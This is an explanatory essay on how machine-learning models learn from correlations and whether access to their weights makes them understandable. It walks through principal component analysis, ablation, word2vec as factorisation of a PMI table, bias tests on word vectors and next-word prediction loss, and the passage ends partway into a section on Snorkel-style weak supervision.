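# How machines learn from correlations with little supervision, and whether what they learn can be read

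## Learning from correlations, and why access might make the result understandable

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which people write a procedure for fitting a model to data and leave the details of the model to that procedure. Spam filters, credit scores, image classifiers and chatbots are all made this way. The procedure relies on correlations in the data. In the narrow statistical sense, correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The broad sense is more useful for machine learning and covers any statistical dependence, so two things correlate if knowing one changes the odds of the other. If an English word contains a *q*, the next letter is very likely to be *u*, and if a street is full of umbrellas, it is more likely to be raining. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes dependence in this sense as "the necessary substance for statistics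 and machine learning".

The trained model is a set of numbers, and anyone who has it can inspect all of them. People disagree about whether inspecting them is enough to understand how the model produces its outputs.

### Correlation and cause

Countries with more storks have more births, and countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) give both correlations in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* as examples where neither thing plausibly causes the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1956 that, unless such a correlation is a coincidence, either the first thing causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else, which statisticians call a confounder, causes both. The size of the country is a likely confounder for storks and births, since a big country has room for more nests and more parents. According to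 *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), observational data cannot distinguish these three cases without further assumptions.

Interfering with a system can show whether a correlation reflects a causal effect. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define X as having a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X that, when X is set to each, give Y different distributions. In their example, which uses made-up measurements, the activity of two genes has the same strong positive correlation with a visible trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Knocking out gene A, which reduces its activity to zero, weakens the trait, but knocking out gene B leaves the trait unchanged. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the scatter plots of the two genes' activity against the trait.

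Most machine learning ignores this distinction because it can predict well without it. *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables* (2017) explains that dependence of any origin is enough for the best possible predictions, as long as new cases come from the same source as the training data. Someone who sees people carrying umbrellas can forecast rain without knowing what causes it. Predictions can fail when the source changes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that a vision system that normally recognises cows with high accuracy may miss a cow on a beach, because cows and beaches seldom appeared together in the training pictures. Researchers call a correlation a shortcut when it predicts well in the training data for a reason unrelated to the intended task, as green pasture does for cows.

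### The algorithm people write and the algorithm that results

The word "algorithm" has two meanings in this field, and much confusion about whether anyone understands these systems comes from mixing them up. The training algorithm is the procedure people write to adjust the model's numbers until the model fits the data. The learned algorithm is the computation that the finished model carries out, which nobody wrote. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but describing the trained network takes millions of numbers. The students they teach come to understand the code, but they do not claim that students understand the numbers.

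Training algorithms also differ in how much they require from people. In supervised learning, people label every example with the correct answer, which is slow and expensive for a million photographs. Weak supervision uses cheap, partial or error-prone labels, such as those from a rule that marks every message containing the word "lottery" as spam. Self-supervised learning takes the answer from the data by hiding part of it, such as a patch of a picture or the next word of a sentence, and scoring the model on how well it predicts the hidden part. Other methods have no answer to predict and are scored only on how well they summarize the data. The last two kinds are both unsupervised learning, because people supply no answers.

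Even in unsupervised learning, people choose the data and the objective, which is the quantity the training algorithm is meant to maximize or minimize. Both choices shape what the algorithm learns, and the oldest methods are simple enough to show how.

### One unsupervised method, by hand

Principal component analysis replaces many correlated measurements with a few new ones that keep as much of the variation as possible. The method goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, but according to *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016), only electronic computers made it feasible for data sets of more than trivial size.

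Suppose we measure the height and arm span of a group of people, then standardise each measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each now has an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, the average product of the standardised measurements is also 0.8.

The method looks for a weighted sum of the two, *a* × height + *b* × span, that varies as much as possible from person to person. Large weights would make any sum vary more, so the rule *a*² + *b*² = 1 keeps them in check. Multiplying out gives

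variance of the sum = *a*² + *b*² + 2 × 0.8 × *ab* = 1 + 1.6*ab*.

Under that rule, the product *ab* is largest when *a* and *b* are equal, at 1/√2 or about 0.71 each, which makes *ab* one half and the variance 1.8. The product is smallest when the weights have the same size and opposite signs, which makes *ab* minus one half and the variance 0.2.

These two variances are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table of numbers stretches or shrinks a direction it does not turn. Multiplying this table by (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), which is the same direction at 1.8 times the length. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), so the factor for that direction is 0.2. The two measurements have a variance of 1 each, 2 in total, so the direction (1, 1) carries 1.8/2, or 90%, of the variation.

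For example, one person is 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.1 above average in arm span. Her score along the main direction is (1.5 + 1.1)/√2, or about 1.84. Working backwards from that score alone gives 1.3 for both measurements, so one number approximates the two with an error of only 0.2 standard deviations each.

The method has found that the two measurements mostly rise and fall together, so a single quantity accounts for most of the differences between people. A human reader would call that quantity size, and the remaining 10% something like proportion. Nobody supplied either idea, but the output contains only two weights of 0.71 and a variance. A person who knows what height and arm span are adds the names afterwards.

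Jolliffe and Cadima analyze nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, found by quarrymen in South Wales and supposed to be from *Kuehneotherium*, an early mammal. The first principal component held 78.8% of the variation and had weights of the same sign on all nine measurements, so they read it as "overall size". The second held 16.7% and gave the three measurements of length the opposite sign to the six of height and width, so they read it as an aspect of shape. Although the analysis used no species labels, plotting the teeth on these two components showed a compact cluster, thought to be one species of *Kuehneotherium*, and a looser group that seemed to belong to a related, still unidentified animal. This is about as readable as a learned result gets, because it consists of eighteen weights, each attached to a named measurement.

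Human choices also affect the result. Variance depends on units, so switching one measurement from metres to centimetres changes the components unless someone standardises the data first. A teaching paper also titled *Principal Component Analysis* (2016) analyses the heights and weights of 30 people without standardising them and gets eigenvalues of 191.46 and 0.76. The first component therefore accounts for 99.6% of the variation, but that share would change with the units.

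The objective matters even more. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) imagines three cameras at odd angles filming a ball on a spring. They record six coordinates 120 times a second, and principal component analysis correctly finds the single line along which the ball moves. The method fails on his next example, a person on a Ferris wheel, because it detects only straight-line relationships. The wheel's angle fully describes the rider's position, but the method can't recover it. Over full turns at a steady speed, the rider's height and sideways position have zero linear correlation, even though knowing one narrows the other down to two possibilities. Neural networks can also detect curved relationships, but their results are far harder to read.

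### Weights, activations and neurons

A neural network consists of small computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how data moves through these layers. Units in the bottom layer take in data such as the pixels of an image. Each unit in the higher layers combines its inputs by a simple mathematical rule and passes the result on, and the top layer produces an answer such as "cat" or "dog".

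A typical neuron does the arithmetic above, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products, and then applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as turning negative sums into zero. With that rule, a neuron with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 would produce 1.84 for the woman in the example and zero for anyone whose two measurements have a negative sum. This output is the neuron's activation. After training, the activations change with every input but the weights stay the same. A language model is a network of such neurons that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

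The simple rule after the sum lets layers of neurons represent curved relations like the Ferris wheel's, but it also leaves the reader without named quantities to interpret. Unlike a weight in the fossil analysis, which belongs to the length or width of a tooth, a weight deep inside a network connects one unnamed neuron to another, and training spreads what the network has learned over many such connections. Castelvecchi quotes the computer scientist Pierre Baldi, who compares this to human memory, where a bunch of synapses, rather than a well-defined sequence of bits, probably holds the first digit of a phone number.

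### The access argument

All the same, a trained network hides nothing from its owner, and that suggests a hopeful argument:

1. Whoever holds a trained model can inspect every number in it and repeat any run.
2. Those numbers, with the input and any random draws, fix the output.
3. So the reasons for the output lie in what the holder can inspect.
4. So an inspector can understand the model's reasoning.

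The premises hold even for systems that choose randomly among several likely outputs, because anyone who records the random choices can reproduce the run. But access must include the ability to run the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that the methods of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network runs, rely on activations from actual runs or on other internal states. The paper itself gives a language model only another network's weights, written out as text, and compares this to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

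Both inferences are open to doubt. One assumes that access to the causes of a network's behavior reveals the reasons for it. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a Humvee by copying his own driving. It did well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He had programmed the computer that did every multiplication behind the swerve, so he had access to all the causes, but he wanted a different kind of explanation. According to Castelvecchi, the network had been using the grassy roadside as a guide to the direction of the road, and the appearance of the bridge caused the error. This is a reason in the sense people care about because it refers to grass and roads and lets someone predict the next failure.

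The causes of a model's behavior need not amount to reasons a person could understand. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) concedes that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description of what a given trained network does. It holds only that some description shorter than a full list of weights and activations ought to exist, and that description could still be much too long for a person to follow. But if a model does have reasons, they must be somewhere among those causes.

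The other doubtful inference is that being able to inspect a network means being able to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording can compute and inspect any aspect of a trained network, but they write that neither they nor anyone they know "feels that they grasp how processing in these networks truly works". They attribute this to how little the networks can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules never to lose. Nobody knows a similarly compact way to judge a position in Go. Networks that classify everyday photographs do not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and the smaller versions are no more readable than the originals. Lillicrap and Kording expect this, because most of what such a network contains comes from a world full of arbitrary details. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns and children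 tend to hold them, and no short formula generates such facts. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through the code that trains them.

This is a strong argument that we can't understand a whole model at once, but a weaker one that we can't understand a single output. Pomerleau's network was as opaque as any other of its day, yet its swerve can be explained in one sentence. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, or a proof that none exists.

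An editorial in the *Guardian* on New Year's Day 2019, which *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes at length, went further. It compared neural networks with a crashed airliner, where investigators can in theory reconstruct each step that led to the crash and understand why it happened. Neural networks, it claimed, "can't even in principle be debugged that way". This is wrong about reconstructing the steps, which is easier for a network because researchers can rerun it to reproduce the error and inspect every intermediate number, while a crash can't be repeated. The editorial may still turn out to be right that for some networks we can't understand why each step happened, but that is an empirical question, so asserting that it is impossible in principle doesn't settle it.

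### Which kinds of opacity access removes

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell gives three reasons why systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores are opaque to the people they affect. First, companies and states keep their systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read code. Third, machine learning at a useful scale produces models that do not fit the way people reason, so even a skilled reader with full access may not understand them.

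Access removes secrecy almost by definition, whether it comes from a court order or from a company that publishes its weights. It doesn't supply the skill to read a model, although someone with access can hire an expert to examine it. Nor does it reduce the mismatch with human reasoning. The argument for access is therefore strongest against a vendor who says that the model is a trade secret, and weakest as a prediction of what the expert will find. Campaigns for transparency tend to treat these three problems as one, so people can mistake an end to secrecy for an end to opacity in general.

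### Testing a reading by changing the model

Suppose an expert examines the activations of a driving network and reports that one neuron detects grass, because its activation is high on pictures with grass and low on the rest. This is a correlation, and it leaves open the same question as the two genes. The neuron may help to turn the wheel, or the grass may affect both the neuron and the steering while nothing later in the network depends on the neuron.

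Intervening can test whether this reading is right. Pomerleau intervened on the input, by testing his software's responses to many different images. An investigator with access to the network's internals can also intervene on a neuron, as a geneticist does on a gene. In an ablation, she sets the neuron's activation to zero, runs the same pictures again and compares the steering. If the neuron detects grass verges and the network uses it to steer, the ablated network should steer worse on grassy roads and as before on roads without grass. She can also raise the activation on a picture of bare tarmac and see whether the network steers as though there were a verge. Both tests apply the definition of a causal effect to a part of the model, by setting that part to different values and checking whether the output differs.

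Researchers can experiment on a trained network under conditions biologists might envy. They can change one part while holding everything else exactly fixed, repeat the run as often as they like, and undo the damage afterwards. Lillicrap and Kording grant that for such a network "we have all the information and can run any experiment".

The results still need careful interpretation. If the steering does not change, the neuron may be irrelevant, or a second neuron may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. If the steering fails on every road, the investigator may have broken something that all outputs depend on, and learned nothing about grass. She therefore needs to check that ablating other neurons does not have the same effect, and that ablating this one leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. Setting an activation to zero can also put the network into a state that no real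 picture would produce, so investigators sometimes substitute the neuron's average activation, or its value from another picture.

Ablation also shows less than people often assume. It can show that a network's behavior depends on a part, but it reveals little about what the part computes. Lillicrap and Kording knew about experiments that remove units when they wrote in 2019 that nobody familiar with such methods would claim to understand the leading networks of the time well. To test whether a part detects grass, and doesn't just matter for steering, the investigator has to predict in advance which pictures an ablation will affect and which it won't. Green walls and brown lawns make better test pictures than another sunny verge, because they separate grass from the color green.

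*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* warns about testing methods on simple, hand-picked problems. Researchers like these problems because they can tell whether a reading of the network makes sense. But they may end up with tools for finding the simple mechanisms they already expected, when the range of algorithms a network could implement is vast and mostly unexplored.

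## Word vectors and next-word prediction

Someone who finds the unfamiliar word "firn" near "glacier", "snow" and "melt" can guess roughly what it means. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea that researchers call the distributional hypothesis. Word vectors apply this idea by representing each word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. The training algorithm computes these numbers using only which words occur near each other.

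Word vectors are a good first case for the access argument because researchers have a formula for much of what the algorithm learns, which they lack for most trained networks.

### Scoring a pair of words

The method starts by pairing each word in a text with its neighbors, say the two words on either side. Suppose a small text yields 10,000 word-context pairs, with "ice" as the word in 100 of them and "cold" as the context in 200. If the two were unrelated, 2% of the 100 "ice" pairs, or 2 pairs, would have "cold" as the context, but the text contains 20.

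Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = ln [ P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*)) ]

The PMI of "ice" and "cold" is ln(20/2) = ln 10, or 2.30. A score of zero means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative score means they do so less often. PMI therefore measures correlation in the broad sense, one pair of words at a time.

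A table of these scores, with a row for every word and a column for every context, contains a good deal of information about meaning. The rows for "ice" and "snow" are similar because both words score highly with "cold" and "winter", even if the two seldom appear side by side. But the table is very large and mostly empty. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg used an English Wikipedia of 1.5 billion words and kept 189,533 distinct terms, which gives nearly 36 billion cells. Counting two neighbors on each side of each word yields at most 6 billion pairs, so at least five cells in six must be empty. Each empty cell represents a pair that never occurs, and the PMI of such a pair is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity.

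A common remedy is to replace every negative score with zero. Levy and Goldberg's intuition for this is that people easily think of things that go with Canada, such as snow, but struggle to name things that don't, such as desert.

### How word2vec learns

The program word2vec produces short vectors without building the table. Its best-known version uses negative sampling, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and Their Compositionality* (Mikolov et al., 2013) introduced as a faster way to train. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in a pair and one for when it is the context, and all of them start as small random numbers. The program then learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. The real pairs come from the text, and the program makes the fake ones by drawing contexts at random, so nobody has to label anything.

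To score a pair, word2vec computes the dot product of the two vectors, *w*·*c*, by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) then turns the dot product into a probability that the pair is real. This probability is 0.5 when the dot product is zero and approaches 1 as the dot product grows.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and "ice" is (1, 0) while the context "cold" is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so word2vec gives the pair a probability of 0.5. The pair is real, meaning it occurs in the text, so the right answer is 1 and the error is 0.5. The training algorithm multiplies each vector by the error and a small step size, then adds the result to the other vector. With a step size of 0.2, "ice" becomes (1, 0.1) and "cold" becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product rises to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. For a fake pair, the right answer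 is 0, so the algorithm subtracts instead of adding. Word2vec repeats this for every real pair in the text, along with a fixed number of fake pairs, often five, per real pair.

The vectors for "ice" and "snow" should end up close together, even though no training step compares the two words, because training on shared contexts such as "cold" moves both vectors in the same direction. Levy and Goldberg say, however, that they know of no formal proof that this must happen.

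### What the training aims at

Levy and Goldberg worked out in 2014 which dot products are best for this task. In the example, "ice" occurs in 100 real pairs. With five fakes for each, word2vec draws 500 random contexts for "ice". "Cold" makes up 2% of contexts, so about 10 of those draws will be "cold". The pair "ice" and "cold" therefore appears about 30 times in training, and 20 of these are real. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 20/30, or two thirds. σ(*x*) equals two thirds when *x* is ln 2, so the best dot product for this pair is about 0.69.

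The general case works in the same way. If *k* is the number of fakes for each real pair, a pair contributes

(observed count) × ln σ(*x*) + *k* × (chance count) × ln σ(−*x*)

to the total that word2vec maximizes, where *x* is the dot product. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^*x* = observed / (*k* × chance), and taking logarithms gives

*w*·*c* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − ln *k*.

With five fakes, the score for "ice" and "cold" falls by ln 5, or 1.61, from 2.30 to 0.69. The released program draws rare words somewhat more often than their frequency warrants, which changes the chance counts but not the argument.

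So word2vec, a small neural network trained on a guessing task, approximates the PMI table with a constant subtracted from every cell. Mathematicians call this factorising the table, because it writes one large table as the product of two thin ones, just as 15 is 3 × 5. With 1,000 numbers per vector, Levy and Goldberg's two thin tables hold about 379 million numbers instead of the full table's 36 billion.

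That saving also makes the result an approximation. As *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) explains, the dot products can match the table exactly only if each vector has at least as many numbers as the table has independent patterns (its rank). Real vectors have far fewer, so each is a compressed version of a word's row in the table. Levy and Goldberg measured the gap with five fakes per pair. Word2vec missed the best possible value of its objective by 36.0% with 500 numbers per vector, and by 7.13% with 1,000.

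Getting closer to the optimum does not always help, either. Levy and Goldberg's simplified version of the table, with the constant subtracted and negative scores set to zero, came within 0.00004% of the best value. Yet it scored only 46.6% on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", compared with 61.9% for word2vec. They suspect that word2vec does better because its objective penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily, and grammar depends on very frequent words such as "the" and "had". If so, the useful part of what word2vec learns depends on which errors it makes when it can't fit everything, and the formula for the optimum does not specify those errors.

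### The order of learning

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, filled much of this gap by solving a slightly different problem exactly. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler curve that matches it when the dot products are small, used one vector per word instead of two, and chose how much each pair counts so that the algebra works out. The target then becomes a table with a different score in each cell:

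(observed − chance) / average of observed and chance.

For "ice" and "cold", this is 18/11, or 1.64. A pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity, so rare pairs can no longer dominate. The best least-squares fit to the ordinary PMI table solves 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, while the best fit to the new table solves 66.3% and word2vec solves 68.0%.

The short vectors that fit this table best lie along its leading eigenvectors, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation. Karkada and colleagues also found when each direction appears. If a direction has eigenvalue λ and its variance starts at a tiny value *s*², it reaches full strength after a time of about

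(1/λ) × ln(λ/*s*²).

If *s*² = 0.0001, a direction with eigenvalue 10 needs about 1.15 units of time, and one with eigenvalue 1 needs 9.21, eight times as long. Training therefore adds the strongest correlations in the text to the vectors first, then weaker ones one at a time until every dimension is used. Stopping early has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) derived a similar order for simple networks that learn the properties of living things. These networks learn the broad distinction between animals and plants before the finer one between birds and fish.

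Karkada and colleagues trained both word2vec and their simplified version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, representing each of 10,000 words with 200 numbers. To see what the directions contain, they listed the words closest to each principal component. Word2vec's first component lies near "jones", "scott", "gary" and "frank", its second near "government", "council" and "national", and its third near "adjacent", "located" and "built". They interpreted these as biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. The hundredth lies near "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid", which have no recognized common topic.

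The solution depends on approximations, and some steps in the argument for random starting values have not yet been proved. Word2vec's own directions also mix slightly as they grow. But the simplified version learns nearly the same components and answers 65.1% of the analogies, so it seems to be a good guide to word2vec.

Building the table of counts and factorising it directly takes about ten minutes on one modest graphics card and gives vectors almost as good as word2vec's. Researchers therefore explained the trained vectors mainly from the text and the training objective, then inspected the vectors to check. This kind of understanding is unusual for the access argument. Lillicrap and Kording expected understanding to come from the training code in this way. Someone with only the vectors would have found them much harder to explain.

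### Neighbors, analogies and prejudices

Closeness between words is the easiest thing to read from a set of word vectors. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To check this measure, researchers ask people to score pairs of words for similarity, then compare the human ranking of the pairs with the ranking from the vectors. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, the correlation between word2vec's ranking and the human one was between 0.63 and 0.72, depending on the word list and the number of fake word pairs used in training.

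Differences between vectors also carry information. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the example that Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France. Word2vec is not explicitly trained to solve analogies, so this result surprised many people and made the method famous.

A right answer to an analogy question shows that the vectors rank the candidate words well, but not that they store a relation such as "capital of" as one exact direction. Levy and Goldberg's search excludes the three words in the question, so the score does not show that the answer would have ranked above them. Karkada and colleagues found that as vectors get longer, "japan" plus "paris" minus "france" can land further from "tokyo" while "tokyo" remains the nearest word, because all the other words have spread out too.

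Word vectors also contain associations that people would rather not find. The 2018 paper on the origins of bias cites an earlier finding that, in word vectors, man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. A single analogy could be a fluke, so Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested for such associations systematically in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. For example, people who respond faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do presumably associate flowers more strongly with pleasantness. The version for vectors, described in *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), replaces response times with similarities between vectors and consists of ten tests.

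Each test uses two sets of target words, such as science and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. A target word's score is its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words. For example, if "physics" averages 0.30 with the male words and 0.20 with the female words, its score is 0.10. If "poetry" averages 0.18 and 0.28, its score is −0.10. The test adds up the scores in each target set, subtracts one total from the other, and calculates how often randomly splitting the same target words into two sets would produce a gap at least as large.

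Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of known human biases with vectors trained on ordinary web text. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), words such as "brother", "father" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than their female counterparts were. These results are stronger evidence than a list of words with unexpectedly close vectors, because the researchers took the tests from psychology instead of picking words after looking at the vectors, and could compare the results with people's responses.

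The distance between two word vectors is evidence about correlations in text. If "physics" is closer to "he" than to "she", people have written about men and physics together more often, or have used the two in similar contexts. We can't tell from the distance how much of this comes from prejudice among writers and how much from the real shortage of women in physics departments. We also can't tell whether a hiring program built on the vectors would treat women unfairly. Finding that out would take an experiment on the program, such as swapping the names on otherwise identical applications.

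### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

Neighbors and analogies depend on how vectors lie relative to one another. Someone used to the fossil teeth might hope for more, and look for a column of numbers that measures how cold a word is, or how formal. In general no such column exists, and one line of algebra shows why. A rotation is a table of numbers *R* for which *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*, where *R*ᵀ is *R* with rows and columns swapped and *I* is the table that leaves every vector unchanged. If we rotate all the vectors together,

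(*Rw*)·(*Rc*) = *w*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*Rc* = *w*ᵀ*c* = *w*·*c*.

Rotating all the word vectors together leaves every dot product the same, so word2vec's predictions stay the same too. For example, let "ice" be (1, 2) and "cold" be (3, 1), with a dot product of 3 + 2 = 5. A quarter turn makes them (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5, although the first number for "ice" has changed from 1 to −2. Karkada and colleagues write that their objective has "no privileged coordinate basis". Two training runs with different random starting values can therefore produce equally good vectors with no number in common.

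Principal components avoid this problem because they are directions in the cloud of vectors and turn along with it. This is why it made sense to ask which words lie near the first component, though not which have a large third coordinate. But the components are ordered by variance, and a high-variance direction need not match an idea that people have a word for, as the hundredth component shows. The difference between past and present tense, for instance, is spread over a handful of leading components, several of which relate to history or change over time.

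### Months in a circle

Rotating the vectors also preserves the shapes they form. In several language models, researchers have found the vectors for the twelve months arranged in a ring, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ring in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and traces it to a regularity in the text. How often two months occur together depends mostly on the gap between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

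A circle reproduces this pattern with only two numbers per month. Put month *m* at the point (cos 30*m*°, sin 30*m*°), like the hours on a clock. The dot product of months *m* and *n* is then

cos 30*m*° cos 30*n*° + sin 30*m*° sin 30*n*° = cos 30(*m* − *n*)°,

which depends only on the gap. It is 0.87 for neighboring months, 0 for months a season apart and −1 for months half a year apart. The paper proves that any table of scores with this symmetry has such waves as its principal components. The slowest wave usually has the largest eigenvalue, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle, and the faster, weaker waves add ripples in further dimensions. Years do not wrap around as months do, and the same theory predicts an open curve for them, which also appears in the data. It even accounts for why researchers can recover a date from the vectors with a simple weighted sum: enough waves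 of different lengths add up to nearly a straight line.

To test this explanation, the researchers deleted every month-to-month score from the Wikipedia table and recomputed the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, so the ring did not come only from those scores. (They left May out of the plot because the word is also a verb.) The information came from other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Thousands of such pairs place each month in the year. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

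This explains more than a plot of a circle could, because it predicts the shape from the text and predicts which changes to the text will leave the shape intact. The predicted shapes also match the activations of large language models, but the proofs cover only word vectors. Word2vec gives "may" a single vector for both the month and the verb, whereas language models adjust to context. When a sentence makes clear that "May" is the month, the ring becomes rounder from one layer to the next, and the theory does not yet explain how. Finding a ring also does not show that the model calculates with it. Showing that requires interventions on the model itself.

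### Predicting the next word

Word vectors ignore word order, and combining them is a poor way to represent phrases. Mikolov and colleagues give the example of "Air Canada", whose meaning does not follow from "air" and "Canada". A language model has to deal with both problems because it predicts each word from the sequence of words before it.

Suppose that "peanut" occurs 100 times in a text, followed by "butter" 80 times, "oil" 15 times and "allergy" 5 times. A model that sees only "peanut" must spread its probability over the possible next words. Its loss on each occasion is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0, and one that gave the right word no chance at all has an infinite loss. If its forecast matches the frequencies, its average loss is

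−(0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.61.

The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Giving each of the three words a probability of one third produces an average loss of 1.10 nats. Giving "butter" 98% and each of the others 1% is overconfident and produces an average loss of 0.94 nats, which is also higher than the loss from predicting the true probabilities.

No forecast has a lower average loss than the true frequencies. If *p* stands for the true frequencies and *q* for any other forecast, the average loss of *q* minus that of *p* is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*). Since ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1, the sum of *p* ln(*q*/*p*) is at most the sum of *q* − *p*, which is zero because both add up to 1, so the difference in loss is never negative. Training a model to lower its loss therefore trains it to predict how often each word follows.

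With one word of context, this is close to what word2vec learns. The definition of PMI rearranges to

ln P(butter | peanut) = PMI(peanut, butter) + ln P(butter),

so the forecast is the correlation score plus a term for how common the word is. If "butter" makes up one word in 10,000, its probability after "peanut" is 8,000 times higher than usual, the PMI is 8.99, and adding ln 0.0001, or −9.21, gives −0.22, which is ln 0.80. Levy and Goldberg showed that another way of training word vectors factorises a table of these conditional probabilities instead of PMI.

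The only way to get below 0.61 nats is to use more context. After "she fried the tofu in peanut", "oil" is far more likely than "butter", so a model that takes frying into account will have a lower loss. In longer passages, a model may predict better by using the grammar of the sentence, recalling the name of a character from three pages back or working out the answer to a sum. The single objective of lowering the average loss therefore rewards a model for learning very different kinds of regularity.

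A table of counts can't capture how the next word depends on many earlier words, because it needs a row for every possible context. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table for one word of context has 10,000 rows, one for two words has 100 million, and one for five words has 10²⁰. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data of modern systems at trillions of words or pieces of words. Even ten trillion words would leave ten million rows for every word of text, so almost all rows would stay empty. Most of those rows are for nonsense, but sensible sequences have the same problem. A sentence of twenty words has usually never appeared before, so the table has no counts from which to predict what comes next.

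A network with hundreds of billions of weights can memorize some passages, but it can't store a separate answer for every context. To predict well, it has to compress what it learns by finding regularities that hold across many contexts. Similar vectors are one way to apply what it learned in one context to another. If "almond" and "peanut" have similar vectors, a network that has learned what follows "fried in peanut" will make a sensible prediction after "fried in almond", even if that phrase never appeared in its training text.

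The simplest of these seem to be the ones word2vec finds. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyzes a simplified next-word predictor and finds that it learns concepts as principal components of the training statistics, starting with the dominant ones. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of words before more complex ones. This order is not universal. With a reweighted training loss, the simplified model in the 2025 paper learned all the components at once. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) found that their language models learned parts of speech before topics, whereas word2vec's leading components are topics. A likely reason is that grammar helps more than topic in predicting the next word, but less in predicting a handful of neighboring words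 regardless of order.

The formulas cover only pairs of words. Simon and colleagues argue that, since researchers can inspect everything, the obstacle to a theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". For word2vec, researchers can avoid the complexity by using a table of counts and its eigenvectors. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for working out what a large language model learns from a thousand words of context, so researchers have to examine the trained network.

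## Labels made by rough rules

Unlike next-word prediction, many tasks need labels from people. A medical researcher may want to find every sentence reporting that a drug caused a disease, but nothing in an article marks those sentences, and experts take a long time to mark thousands of them. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposes that experts write rough labeling rules instead. Each rule is a short program that votes yes, votes no or abstains. The method estimates how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree, combines their votes into labels, and trains a model on those labels.

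The group's software for this is called Snorkel. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one rule checks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease. It labels the pair "yes" if the chemical comes first, "no" if the disease does, and gives no label if the word is missing. Another rule looks the pair up in a database of known chemical effects.

### Reliability from agreement

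Write yes as +1 and no as −1, and let *Y* be the true answer, which nobody has seen. A rule's vote times *Y* is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong. For a rule that is right 90% of the time, this averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. We can call that average the rule's reliability:

reliability = 2 × accuracy − 1.

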